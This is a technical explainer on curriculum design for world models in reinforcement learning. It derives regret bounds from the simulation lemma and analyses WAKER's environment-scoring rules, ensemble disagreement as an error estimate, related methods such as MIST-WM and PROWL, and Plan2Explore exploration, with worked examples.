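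$$\hat{V}(z_0) - V(z_0) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim \hat{d}(\pi)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \hat{T}}[V(z')] - \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim T}[V(z')]\right].$$

Here d̂(π) is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits inside the world model, with later steps counting for less.

A single wrong prediction can only do so much damage. No state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is the return from earning 1 at every step forever, and the damage also depends on how much probability the model puts in the wrong place. Rigter and colleagues measure the latter by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. They bound the effect of one wrong prediction by 2TV/(1 − γ), which gives their version of the lemma:

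$$\left|\hat{V}(\pi) - V(\pi)\right| \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim \hat{d}(\pi)}\left[\text{TV}(\hat{T}, T)\right].$$

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a wrong prediction can spoil all the return that follows, and the other because the model can be wrong at every step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon and notes that the loss grows with its square.

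The lemma is about one policy in two sets of dynamics, whereas regret is about two policies in the real environment. The link between them is that π̂ is the best policy inside the model, so V̂(π̂) is at least V̂(π*). Adding the difference between these to the regret and rearranging gives

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat{\pi}) \le \left[V(\pi^*) - \hat{V}(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\hat{V}(\hat{\pi}) - V(\hat{\pi})\right].$$

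The agent can lose return because the model undervalues the best policy or overvalues the policy that looks best. Each bracket compares a single policy across the two sets of dynamics, so the simulation lemma applies to both. The regret is therefore at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the sum of the model's expected errors under π* and π̂.

Both policies depend on the reward, so nobody knows them during data collection. But the reward affects the bound only by determining which two policies appear in it. Rigter and colleagues replace both with an exploration policy, defined for each environment as the policy under which the model's expected error is largest:

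$$\pi^{\text{expl}}_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim \hat{d}_{\theta}(\pi)}\left[\text{TV}(\hat{T}, T)\right].$$

By definition, neither π* nor π̂ can have a larger expected error than this, so for every reward function

$$\text{Regret}(\hat{\pi}, \theta, R) \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim \hat{d}_{\theta}(\pi^{\text{expl}}_{\theta})}\left[\text{TV}(\hat{T}, T)\right].$$

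The expectation on the right is the world model error for θ. The minimax world model error problem is to find the learned dynamics that minimize the largest world model error over all environments. WAKER, the algorithm that Rigter and colleagues use to choose environments, is based on this objective.

Measuring the model's error on stored data would be simpler, but the bound then depends on which policy collected the data. The *Survey* gives a simulation lemma for this case, with an extra term for how far the policy being evaluated departs from the one that collected the data. For example, a model may predict everything the robot did during exploration and still be wrong about a backflip. Measuring error under the error-maximising policy removes the extra term but requires finding that policy.

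### How small the error has to be

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). The bound is informative only when it is below this value, which requires an error below (1 − γ)/(4γ).

| Discount γ | Multiplier 4γ/(1 − γ)² | Largest possible regret | Error needed for an informative bound | The same with half the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 | 10 | below 0.028 | below 0.056 |
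| 0.99 | 39,600 | 100 | below 0.0025 | below 0.0051 |

The last column is there because the multiplier is twice as large as it needs to be. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing a share TV of the probability changes an expected value by at most TV/(1 − γ), without the factor of 2. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states the classic lemma using an error measure equal to twice the TV. When that measure is converted to TV, the lemma has the smaller constant.

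Even with the smaller multiplier, the model can misplace only about half of one per cent of the probability at γ = 0.99, averaged over the states where it is worst. That is hard to achieve for a network that learns from camera images. It is even harder when the latent state is continuous, because TV does not measure how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If the true and predicted next states follow bell curves of the same width, a TV below 0.0025 requires their centres to agree to within about 0.6 per cent of a standard deviation. Two deterministic predictions that differ at all have a TV of 1, however close they are.

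Errors this small can still cause large regret. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it walks and 0.51 for each step it crouches, with γ = 0.99. In reality it never falls, so walking has a discounted return of 100 and crouching 51. The world model is accurate except that it gives the robot a 1 per cent chance of falling at each walking step and never getting up. Inside the model, the return from walking is then only 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.3. The agent therefore learns to crouch, and its regret is 49 out of a possible 100. The world model error is only about 0.005, because the imagined robot spends about half of the discounted time on the ground, where the model makes no mistakes.

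Lobel and Parr use a pair of environments like the walking half of this example to show how large the difference in return can get. If the model's error is 0.01 in every state, the classic lemma bounds the error in a policy's return at 99, while the true maximum is 49.7. They trace the gap to the usual proof, which compounds errors until the misplaced probability exceeds 100%. The version with an average largely avoids this because it counts errors only where the imagined agent goes. In the walking example, with the smaller multiplier, it also gives 49.7.

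Their version of the lemma also covers reward errors. Rigter and colleagues leave these out of their theory, although they use a learned reward predictor in practice. At γ = 0.99, a reward predictor that is off by 0.01 in every state can change a policy's return by at most 1, about a fiftieth of the effect of an equal error in the dynamics.

So the bound can't certify a trained model. The error would have to be tiny, and it can't be computed without T, which is unknown. The bound is still useful for deciding which errors to reduce. The multiplier is the same for every environment, so the guarantee is weakest where the error is largest, which is a reason to collect data there.

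### An upper bound, and a partial converse

In the introduction to their paper, Rigter and colleagues say they prove that minimising the maximum regret is equivalent to minimising the maximum model error. Their proof shows only that the error is an upper bound on the regret, which is how they describe the result elsewhere in the paper and in their conference slides. Low error therefore guarantees low regret, but high error does not imply high regret.

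For example, suppose a robot sits on a conveyor belt, and its actions don't affect which state comes next. The model has learned this but predicts the belt's route completely wrong, so its error is close to 1. Because actions have no later consequences, the best policy is to choose the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. This policy is also optimal in the model, so the regret is zero for every reward function. A curriculum based on model error would still keep collecting data about the belt.

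Under other conditions, good performance does require an accurate model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many goals, each made up of a sequence of up to n sub-goals. Suppose that on every goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that one can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone, with an error in each probability P of at most

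$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the agent performs within 10 per cent of the best possible on goals with up to 51 sub-goals, its behaviour determines a transition probability of 0.5 to within about 0.105.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent's first action shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and many such choices together narrow down the probability. On the conveyor belt, a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't set up this kind of choice, because the state doesn't record what the robot chose earlier.

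The theorem suggests that reducing model error is rarely wasted if the agent will later face a wide enough range of long tasks. However, it covers only fully observable environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach any state from any other. A robot working from camera images generally meets none of these conditions. The theorem also allows large relative errors in rare transitions, such as falls, which a robust robot may need to model accurately.

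### One policy for all environments

In the theory, each environment has its own policy, the one that is best in the model for that θ. In practice, Rigter and colleagues train a single policy for each task and use it in every environment. The single policy can do just as well if the latent state always reveals the environment, because it can then behave differently in each one.

If the latent state doesn't reveal which environment the agent is in, the policy will have some regret even with a perfect model of every environment's dynamics. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal at opposite ends. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. The best policy for each maze earns 1, but a policy that can't tell the mazes apart averages at most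 0 across the two. Training therefore can't bring its regret below 1 in both mazes.

How much a single policy loses depends mainly on whether the agent can recover from a wrong guess. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares an ideal policy with memory, trained on a uniform mixture of environments, to the best policy for the environment the agent actually faces. For a finite set of environments, the loss over an episode of H steps grows at most in proportion to log³H if every two environments differ clearly in at least one state and action. Without that condition, it grows roughly as the square root of H. In both cases, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

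These results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. A robot that enters the wrong arm of the T loses only the time the detour takes if it can walk back out, but it loses the rest of the episode if it falls into a pit there.

Regret that can't be reduced also affects the objective itself. Beukman and colleagues give an example that combines T-mazes with ordinary mazes, where the agent has regret of at most 0.9 that it could still reduce. A minimax-regret curriculum neglects the ordinary mazes because the largest regret is always in the T-mazes. The criterion also doesn't depend on how the agent does in the ordinary mazes, as long as its regret there stays below 1. Beukman and colleagues propose fixing the agent's behaviour in the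 worst levels, minimising the largest regret over the remaining levels, and repeating.

Minimax world model error has the same weakness. If the error in one environment can't fall below 0.3, then any model that reaches 0.3 there and has errors of up to 0.3 everywhere else is optimal by this criterion, even if those other errors could be much lower.

### Preparing for every reward

The maximum over all reward functions includes tasks no one would ever set, such as placing the robot's left foot on one particular pebble. Preparing for these tasks can take data and network capacity away from the dynamics that matter.

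Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, illustrate this with a room where a television shows static. If the task has nothing to do with the television, a simulator that leaves out the static still gives the correct return for every policy. It scores poorly on a reward-free measure, however, because it doesn't reproduce what the agent would see. Dann and colleagues prefer to minimise the largest difference between a policy's real and simulated returns under a known reward. They argue that trying to copy the physics perfectly is inefficient when the model is too small to do so.

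The encoder of Rigter and colleagues can't discard the static either, because their second assumption has to hold for every reward, including one that depends on the television. Modelling the static is wasteful if no such task comes up. But if someone later wants the robot to switch the television off when the signal fails, a simulator without the static will be useless for that task. How general the simulator should be depends on how well the designers can predict the tasks.

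In environments with a finite number of states, Jin and colleagues' reward-free algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the episode length and ε is the tolerated shortfall. Later algorithms reduced H⁵ to H³. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, when the dynamics may differ from one step of the episode to the next.

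If the reward instead comes from a list the designers fixed in advance, H³SA/ε² episodes are enough for small ε, even when the list is fairly long. That is as few as a single known reward would require, and in an environment with 1,000 states it is about 1,000 times fewer than the full reward-free objective requires. So designers who can write down even a rough list of likely tasks may be better off without that objective.

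Randomness itself doesn't count as error under the definition that Rigter and colleagues use, because TV compares the predicted distribution with the true one. A model has zero error if it gives each pixel of the static the right probability of being black or white and gets any dependence between pixels right, even though it can't predict a single frame. Squared prediction error, by contrast, includes randomness. For a fair coin scored as 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however many tosses the model has seen. A curriculum guided by the true world model error would stop collecting data about the static once the model had learned its distribution. But computing that error requires T, and the estimators people use instead can include noise in the error.

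## Scoring environments and choosing the next one

A curriculum that aims to reduce the largest world model error must first estimate where that error is. In WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness), Rigter and colleagues train ten extra networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much their predictions differ in each environment. In its main form, WAKER then collects data more often in the environments where the predictions differ most.

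### One cycle of WAKER

WAKER keeps a data buffer, which holds the real episodes so far, and a table with one score for each θ it has visited. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose an environment. With probability 0.2, draw θ uniformly at random. Otherwise draw it from the table, favouring high scores.
2. Run the exploration policy in that environment for one episode and add the episode to the buffer.
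3. Train the world model on batches from the whole buffer.
4. Pick stored episodes at random and encode them as latent states. From each state, run the exploration policy inside the world model for 15 steps.
5. Average the disagreement between the ten networks over each imagined rollout, and use the result to update the score of the environment that the stored episode came from.

The exploration policy also trains on these rollouts, by default to reach states where the networks disagree.

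The world model is DreamerV2 with its default settings. The ten networks are fully connected and take DreamerV2's latent state and an action as input, so they all depend on the same encoder. DreamerV2's own dynamics model generates the rollouts. In the existing code, such networks predicted only part of the next latent state. Rigter and colleagues made them predict all of it because their regret bound concerns the error in the whole state.

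Unlike PLR, WAKER can update an environment's score without revisiting that environment, because it generates new imagined rollouts from old episodes. But these rollouts start from places the robot has already been, so the score provides little information about parts of the terrain that no episode has come near.

Single readings are noisy, so WAKER keeps a running average. If δ<sub>θ</sub> is the latest reading for an environment, its score becomes

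$$\bar{\delta}_\theta \leftarrow 0.9999\,\bar{\delta}_\theta + 0.0001\,\delta_\theta.$$

A reading loses half its weight after about 6,900 further readings from the same environment. If each of the 100 imagined rollouts per real step supplies a reading, an environment that makes up 1 per cent of the buffer gets about one reading per real step, so its score takes about 6,900 real steps to move halfway to a new level. At 0.1 per cent of the buffer, it takes about 69,000. Scores therefore react most slowly for the environments with the least data, which may be the ones that most need attention.

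### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Let μ<sub>i</sub>(z, a) be the average next latent state that network i predicts. WAKER's estimate is the variance of these predictions across the networks, averaged over the states and actions in the imagined rollouts:

$$\text{World model error}(\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{z,a}\left[\text{Var}_i\left(\mu_i(z,a)\right)\right].$$

The ten networks start from different random weights. Training makes their predictions converge where data is plentiful, but where data is scarce, each network extrapolates differently. A wide spread in their predictions suggests that the model has seen too little of that part of the environment, and it is likely to be wrong there.

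A standard identity shows how much of the error this captures. If μ is the true average next state and μ̄ is the mean of the N predictions, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\mu_i - \mu\|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\mu_i - \bar{\mu}\|^2 + \|\bar{\mu} - \mu\|^2.$$

The left-hand side is the networks' average squared error, and the right-hand side splits it into their disagreement and the error they share. If a robot's foot will land 10 cm ahead, two networks that predict 9 and 11 have an average squared error of 1, all of which is disagreement. Two networks that predict 6.9 and 7.1 have an average squared error of 9.01, of which only 0.01 is disagreement.

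Low disagreement doesn't prove that any of the networks are right, although high disagreement does prove that some are wrong. The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to the scores, because bounding regret requires a quantity at least as large as the error, and disagreement is at most as large as the networks' squared error. Disagreement also compares only the predicted averages, so it is zero if all ten networks predict the right average landing point but far too little variation around it.

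In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) compared disagreement between predictors with physical error in Push-T, a task where a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block. They used DINO-WM, a world model that puts a small predictor on top of a frozen, pretrained image encoder. They trained three of these predictors to measure disagreement, and a separate network that estimates the block's position from a latent state to measure physical error in pixels. For predictions one step ahead under familiar physics, the rank correlation between disagreement and physical error was 0.56, but it fell to near chance over imagined rollouts of up to 50 steps.

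Khan and Šiljak then changed the physics in the middle of a rollout. When the floor turned slippery, physical error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times its normal level. A change in the lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the predictors' input use: they received the pusher's velocity as a number and didn't use the block's response to earlier pushes, which is the only evidence of friction. Since all the predictors failed to use this evidence, Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied ensemble to help.

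WAKER is less exposed to this failure because it trains on slippery floors once it has visited some, whereas Khan and Šiljak's predictors were never trained on any. It also only has to rank whole environments, and it averages many readings for each, which reduces noise but not bias. If the encoder discards the evidence of friction, all ten networks receive the same input for slippery and rough floors, and they may agree on an intermediate prediction that is wrong for both.

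The imagined rollouts are another possible source of bias. Khan and Šiljak describe a finding by Berger and colleagues that long rollouts in recurrent world models like Dreamer's drift towards familiar regions of latent space. Disagreement shrinks there, even as the rollout gets further from reality. WAKER's rollouts are short and start from real states, which presumably limits the drift.

Disagreement can also be too high. In Push-T it mostly followed how much the block was moving. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, had a similar problem with a world model of 200 simulated tasks. They estimate its errors from three signals that need no ensemble, including the variance between predictions generated from different random seeds. All three rose whenever a lot was moving in the scene, so they divide each signal by the task's average change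 in latent state from one step to the next. WAKER does not correct for movement. A robot tumbling down a slope moves more than one standing on flat ground, so part of the higher score for steep terrain may reflect movement rather than error.

### WAKER-M: choosing by the size of the error

Rigter and colleagues propose two ways to turn the estimates into choices. WAKER-M uses the magnitude of the running average. It subtracts the mean score over all environments in the table and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a standardised score s<sub>θ</sub>. It then samples from a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of an environment grows exponentially with its score:

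$$P_{\text{score}}(\theta) = \frac{e^{s_\theta/\eta}}{\sum_{\theta'} e^{s_{\theta'}/\eta}}.$$

The temperature η controls how strongly sampling favors environments with high scores. At a low temperature, nearly all draws go to the highest-scoring environment, and at a high one the draws are almost uniform. WAKER-M uses a temperature of 1.

Suppose the table holds four terrains with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is about 0.187.

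| | Flat | Gentle | Rolling | Steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Standardised score | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |
| e to the power of that score | 0.34 | 0.59 | 1 | 4.97 |
| Share of score-based draws | 5% | 8% | 14% | 72% |
| Share with 20% uniform sampling | 9% | 12% | 17% | 63% |

The last row is 0.8 times the row above plus 5 percentage points, which is each terrain's quarter of the 20 per cent of episodes drawn uniformly. Steep terrain gets 63 per cent of the episodes, compared with 25 under uniform sampling, and flat terrain still gets 9, so the preference for the top score is much milder than PLR's.

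Standardising makes the choice independent of the scale of the scores, so Rigter and colleagues could use the same temperature in every domain. But it also discards the size of the differences, so the choice can depend on differences too small to matter. Scores of 0.100, 0.101, 0.102 and 0.105 have the same standardised values as those in the table, so the steep terrain would still get 63 per cent of the episodes, although its score is only 5 per cent higher than flat ground's. Rigter and colleagues intend WAKER-M to favour the highest scores regardless of scale, because the objective is to reduce the maximum. If the extra data brings the steep terrain's score below the others, WAKER-M favours whichever terrain then has the highest score.

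The effect of an extreme score depends on the number of environments. With four environments, no score can be more than √3 (about 1.73) standard deviations above the mean, which limits the top environment to 77 per cent of score-based draws. With 1,000 environments, one outlier can be 31.6 standard deviations above the mean and get practically all of these draws. Cho and colleagues avoid this in TRACED by sampling each environment in proportion to 1 divided by the rank of its score. The four terrains would then get 12, 16, 24 and 48 per cent of the replay draws, however extreme the top score was. WAKER-M instead relies on its uniform draws to keep the other environments in the data.

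Rigter and colleagues did not tune the 20 per cent share of uniform draws. For the temperature, they tried 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in Clean Up, where a simple robot pushes coloured blocks to goal areas, with two runs of 5 million steps for each value. They kept the value with the best worst-case performance on one task, sorting the blocks by colour. They therefore used a known reward to help set the temperature, though the data collection itself uses none.

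### WAKER-R: choosing by the rate of improvement

WAKER-R favours the environments where the error estimate is falling fastest, a form of learning progress. After every 10,000 real steps, it calculates how much each running average has dropped:

$$\Delta_\theta = \bar{\delta}_\theta^{\,\text{old}} - \bar{\delta}_\theta^{\,\text{new}}.$$

The estimates change slowly, so WAKER-R smooths the drops with another running average. Its factor is 0.95, so a drop loses half its weight after about 135,000 steps. WAKER-R then divides each smoothed drop by the mean absolute value of all the smoothed drops and samples at a temperature of 0.5.

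Suppose that the smoothed drops for the same four terrains are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01.

| | Flat | Gentle | Rolling | Steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Smoothed drop per 10,000 steps | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Drop divided by the mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of score-based draws | 1% | 10% | 78% | 10% |
| Share with 20% uniform sampling | 6% | 13% | 67% | 13% |

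WAKER-R samples the rolling terrain most often, because the model is improving fastest there. It samples gentle and steep terrain equally often, although the steep terrain's estimated error is three times as large. If all four scores fell at the same rate, each terrain would get a quarter of the episodes. Unlike WAKER-M, WAKER-R doesn't standardise, because dividing by the standard deviation would magnify tiny differences between nearly equal rates.

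As a side effect, an environment whose score is rising gets less data than one whose score is constant, because a rise counts as a negative drop. Yet disagreement may rise for a good reason, for example when the exploration policy learns to make the robot jump and the model has never seen a landing. Only the uniform draws guarantee that the robot returns to that environment.

The two variants produced different curricula. On Terrain Walker, WAKER-M sampled almost uniformly for the first 0.3 million steps, then favoured high, closely spaced bumps. WAKER-R stayed close to uniform until about 2 million steps, which suggests that the estimated error was falling at a similar rate everywhere. It then favoured steeper terrain, because the error estimates for simple terrain had stopped falling. In Clean Up, WAKER-R concentrated on large arenas with many blocks for the first million steps and spread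 out later, while WAKER-M favoured such arenas throughout. WAKER-R favours whatever the model is currently learning fastest, so its curriculum doesn't always go from easy to hard.

WAKER-M is closer to the minimax objective, and it did better overall in Rigter and colleagues' tests. WAKER-R makes the most sense when some environments are so noisy that their estimated error stays high no matter how much data the robot collects.

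### One model for two domains

Rigter and colleagues also trained a single world model on both Terrain Walker and Clean Up. Before each episode, WAKER-M had to choose the task, walking or pushing blocks, as well as the terrain or arena. The scale of the disagreement can differ between such different domains for reasons unrelated to the model's error. The variance of a prediction depends on how much the latent state changes, and a side view of a walking robot changes differently from an overhead view of a point pushing blocks.

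Suppose four block arenas score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four terrains score 1, 2, 3 and 6. If WAKER-M standardised all eight scores together, the arenas would get only 12 per cent of the score-based draws in total. The hardest arena would get less than 4 per cent, and the hardest terrain about 63 per cent. Rigter and colleagues instead standardise the scores within each domain and then combine the two lists. Each domain then gets half of the draws, and its hardest environment gets 36 per cent of all draws.

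However, standardising each domain separately removes any real difference between them. If the model were much worse at walking, the scores would no longer reflect that. Each entry in the table also carries its own weight, so with similarly shaped scores, a domain with ten times as many entries would get about ten times as many draws. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that they standardised the domains separately because the estimates weren't comparable, and they leave better calibrated estimates to other research. Hansen and Wang's correction for movement might be more suitable, since it adjusts each task's signal by a measured quantity and doesn't force all tasks to have the same average.

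### The limits of a table

A table works well in Clean Up because five arena sizes, at most four blocks and two colours give only 35 combinations. Terrain Walker's two parameters are continuous, so almost every uniform draw adds a new terrain to the table. Score-based draws can only return the robot to terrains already there. Since only uniform draws add new terrains, and 2.2 per cent of them land in the steepest corner, the robot gets a new terrain from that corner only about once in 225 episodes.

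The entries also don't share information. Readings from a terrain with an amplitude of 0.80 don't affect the score of a nearly identical terrain with an amplitude of 0.81. This wastes data when there are two parameters and becomes unworkable when there are many. The walking-robot comparison by Gilewicz and colleagues varied eight terrain parameters. If each took only ten values, the table would need 100 million entries, far more than the number of steps in WAKER's training runs.

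Rigter and colleagues plan to replace the table with a function that predicts uncertainty from θ. It could score terrains that the robot has never visited, although its predictions might be poor where there is little data. *ConfAL-WM* (2026) takes a related approach for world models that generate video of robot arms. It trains a small network to predict, from the world model's internal features, which parts of the upcoming frames will be wrong. It combines these predictions into a score for each task and uses the scores to divide a limited data budget among the tasks. In RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, further training on 40 per cent of the data, chosen this way, improved the model.

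### MIST-WM

MIST-WM is closely related to WAKER and is designed for an agent that learns a series of tasks. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds it on DreamerV3. The name stands for Minimal, Sufficient and Task-specific World Model, because the system is meant to keep only the parts of the latent state that matter for the task. One set of experiments uses only ten environments, all variants of a scene where a simulated arm handles three cubes. The variants differ in one physical factor at a time, such as mass or friction.

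The agent first explores every environment. MIST-WM then scores each one by adding a reward-prediction loss to the ensemble's disagreement:

$$C_T = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\text{Var}_i\left(f_i(s,a)\right) - \log p(r \mid s,a)\right].$$

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the next state that network i predicts, and p(r | s, a) is the probability the model assigned to the reward the agent received. The method always picks the environment with the largest score, collects more data there, and repeats the process to reduce the worst error.

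MIST-WM is not reward-free, because its score contains r. The reward term makes sense when the tasks are known, since an agent trained in imagination also performs worse if the model predicts rewards badly, and disagreement about the next state doesn't measure reward errors. But the two terms have different units and the formula has no weight to balance them, so whichever term varies more between environments will mostly determine which environment is chosen.

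The paper's appendix describes a different rule, which is closer to WAKER's. It scores environments only by the disagreement among five networks, and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. It draws 30 per cent of environments at random and the rest from a Boltzmann distribution over the scores, at a temperature of 0.1. With the four terrains, the steep one gets 99.7 per cent of the score-based draws and 77 per cent of all draws, while each of the others gets about 7.5 per cent of all draws. The score-based part is therefore almost the same as always picking the highest-scoring environment. The practical differences are that this rule has no reward term and that its random draws prevent one environment with a persistently high score from taking all the data.

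To test the curriculum, Feng and colleagues replaced it with a random order. Performance fell more on generalisation to new tasks and combinations of skills than on learning single tasks. They plot the drops but don't state their sizes. This is evidence that the order matters, but it doesn't show whether disagreement or reward loss is responsible, or whether choosing the largest error is better than another sensible order, such as easy to hard.

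### Other ways to find a model's errors

Some recent methods measure the model's error directly. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, train a policy to find action sequences in Minecraft that a video world model predicts badly. After each sequence, they compare the prediction with what happened in the game, so they need no ensemble. The score of a sequence τ is

$$\text{score}(\tau) = \text{std}(\ell_{\text{latent}}) + \lambda\,\text{std}(\ell_{\text{motion}}) + \Delta\ell_{\text{latent}},$$

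where ℓ<sub>latent</sub> is the error in the latent state, ℓ<sub>motion</sub> is the error in how things move on screen, and λ sets the weight of the motion error. The function std standardises across a buffer of sequences, much as WAKER-M standardises across environments. The last term is the change in latent error since the previous scoring, and it works in the opposite direction to WAKER-R. A sequence loses priority once the model has learned to predict it, and gains priority if the prediction gets worse.

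Measured error can reveal mistakes that all members of an ensemble share. In Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor test, for example, the measured one-step error in latent space rose to 2.08 times its normal level while the ensemble's disagreement fell. But measuring error requires the real outcome, so it can't score imagined rollouts, and it counts randomness in the environment as error. PROWL chooses action sequences within one game, not environments from a family. On three Minecraft tasks the model hadn't trained on, its average latent error was 2.5 per cent lower than when the same procedure used an ordinary policy, based on a single run of each.

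Hansen and Wang also use their signals to choose actions within an environment. They imagine several candidate action sequences, score each by its predicted error, and carry out the highest-scoring one. With as few as 50 real episodes collected this way, they could adapt their world model to an environment it had never seen. To balance data between tasks, however, they sample every task equally often, because the 20 tasks with the most data supplied 26 per cent of the frames and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7 per cent.

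WAKER's experiments all run in simulators, where changing θ takes no effort. With a physical robot, someone has to build the steeper slope or put out more blocks, and may prefer to decide by eye where the model needs more data. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), people wearing virtual-reality headsets moved around inside a humanoid robot's world model, looking for situations that the model handled badly. They then collected real data in those situations and retrained the model, over seven rounds.

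*PlayWorld* (2026) has a robot arm try as wide a variety of behaviours as possible instead of letting the model's uncertainty direct it. The paper argues that the uncertainty signal can be unstable while the robot is running, requires frequent updates to a large video model, and shifts with every update, which makes the robot harder to monitor and keep safe.

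## Exploring inside the chosen environment

Sending the robot to steep terrain helps only if it reaches states that the model gets wrong. If it falls at the start of every episode, WAKER mostly collects data on the robot lying on a slope. The exploration policy determines which states the robot reaches. By default, WAKER uses Plan2Explore, which rewards the policy for reaching states where an ensemble of networks disagrees. Dann and colleagues instead reward the policy for measured error, starting from a different view of which errors matter.

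### Why the policy should look for errors

WAKER's regret bound measures the model's error under the exploration policy that maximizes that error. Under any other policy, the measured error may be far smaller than the error a task policy will encounter.

Suppose a robot can climb onto a ledge only by choosing the right one of two actions 20 times in a row. A random policy succeeds about once in a million episodes, so the model gets almost no data about the ledge. Its average error under that policy can still be close to zero, because the policy almost never reaches the ledge. If someone later wants the robot to walk along the ledge, the agent will train mostly on the model's guesses. Random exploration also distorts the choice of environments in WAKER, which scores them using imagined rollouts of the exploration policy. Rigter and colleagues found that Plan2Explore gave better results than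 random exploration whichever way they chose environments.

### Plan2Explore

An intrinsic reward is one that the training program computes from the agent's own experience or model, without any task. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) used the variance among several networks' predictions as an intrinsic reward. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, trained a policy on this kind of reward inside a world model, and called the method Plan2Explore. The exploration policy maximises

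$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat{T}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\text{Var}_i\left(\mu_i(z_t,a_t)\right)\right],$$

where μ<sub>i</sub> is the prediction of network i and the rollout takes place in the learned dynamics T̂. The original version has five small networks, each of which predicts the encoder's 1,024-number summary of the next image. Training follows the same cycle as WAKER's, without the choice of environment. Disagreement falls where data accumulates, so the policy moves on to other places.

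Because the objective sums over future steps, the policy will pass through familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one. Without a model to plan in, an agent can work out how novel a state was only after visiting it, when the state is already less novel. To test this, Sekar and colleagues compared Plan2Explore with a version that could plan only one step beyond the stored data. They gave each agent a million steps without reward, then 150,000 steps with reward. Over eight tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 644 out of a possible 1,000, and the one-step version averaged 259.

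Sekar and colleagues justify using the variance by relating it to expected information gain, the amount that the next observation would reveal about the correct model parameters w:

$$I(h;w \mid s,a) = H(h \mid s,a) - H(h \mid w,s,a).$$

Here h is the next image's encoding and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about h, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the right parameters. All the networks in the ensemble use the same fixed amount of noise, so the second term is constant. The most informative action is therefore the one whose outcome is most uncertain under the whole ensemble, and this uncertainty grows as the networks' predictions differ more. The entropy of the combined prediction has no simple formula, so the variance is a convenient substitute.

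The main test used 20 simulated control tasks with camera images. Each agent explored for 3.5 million steps without rewards, and a task policy was then trained purely in imagination. The table shows average returns for some of the tasks. "Curiosity" rewards the agent for reaching states that the model predicted badly. Dreamer, included for comparison, received the task's reward throughout.

| | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random actions | Dreamer |
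|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Pendulum, swing up | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Hopper, hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Quadruped, walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

Plan2Explore reaches 81 per cent of Dreamer's average score without access to rewards. Random actions are almost useless for the cheetah, which has to coordinate its legs to move forward, but they do better than Plan2Explore on four of the 20 tasks. Three of those involve a finger flicking a spinner, where random movements presumably produce enough variety. Plan2Explore's lead over curiosity is less secure than it appears from the averages, because it scores higher on 12 tasks but lower on 8, and the pendulum alone accounts for half of the difference in average score.

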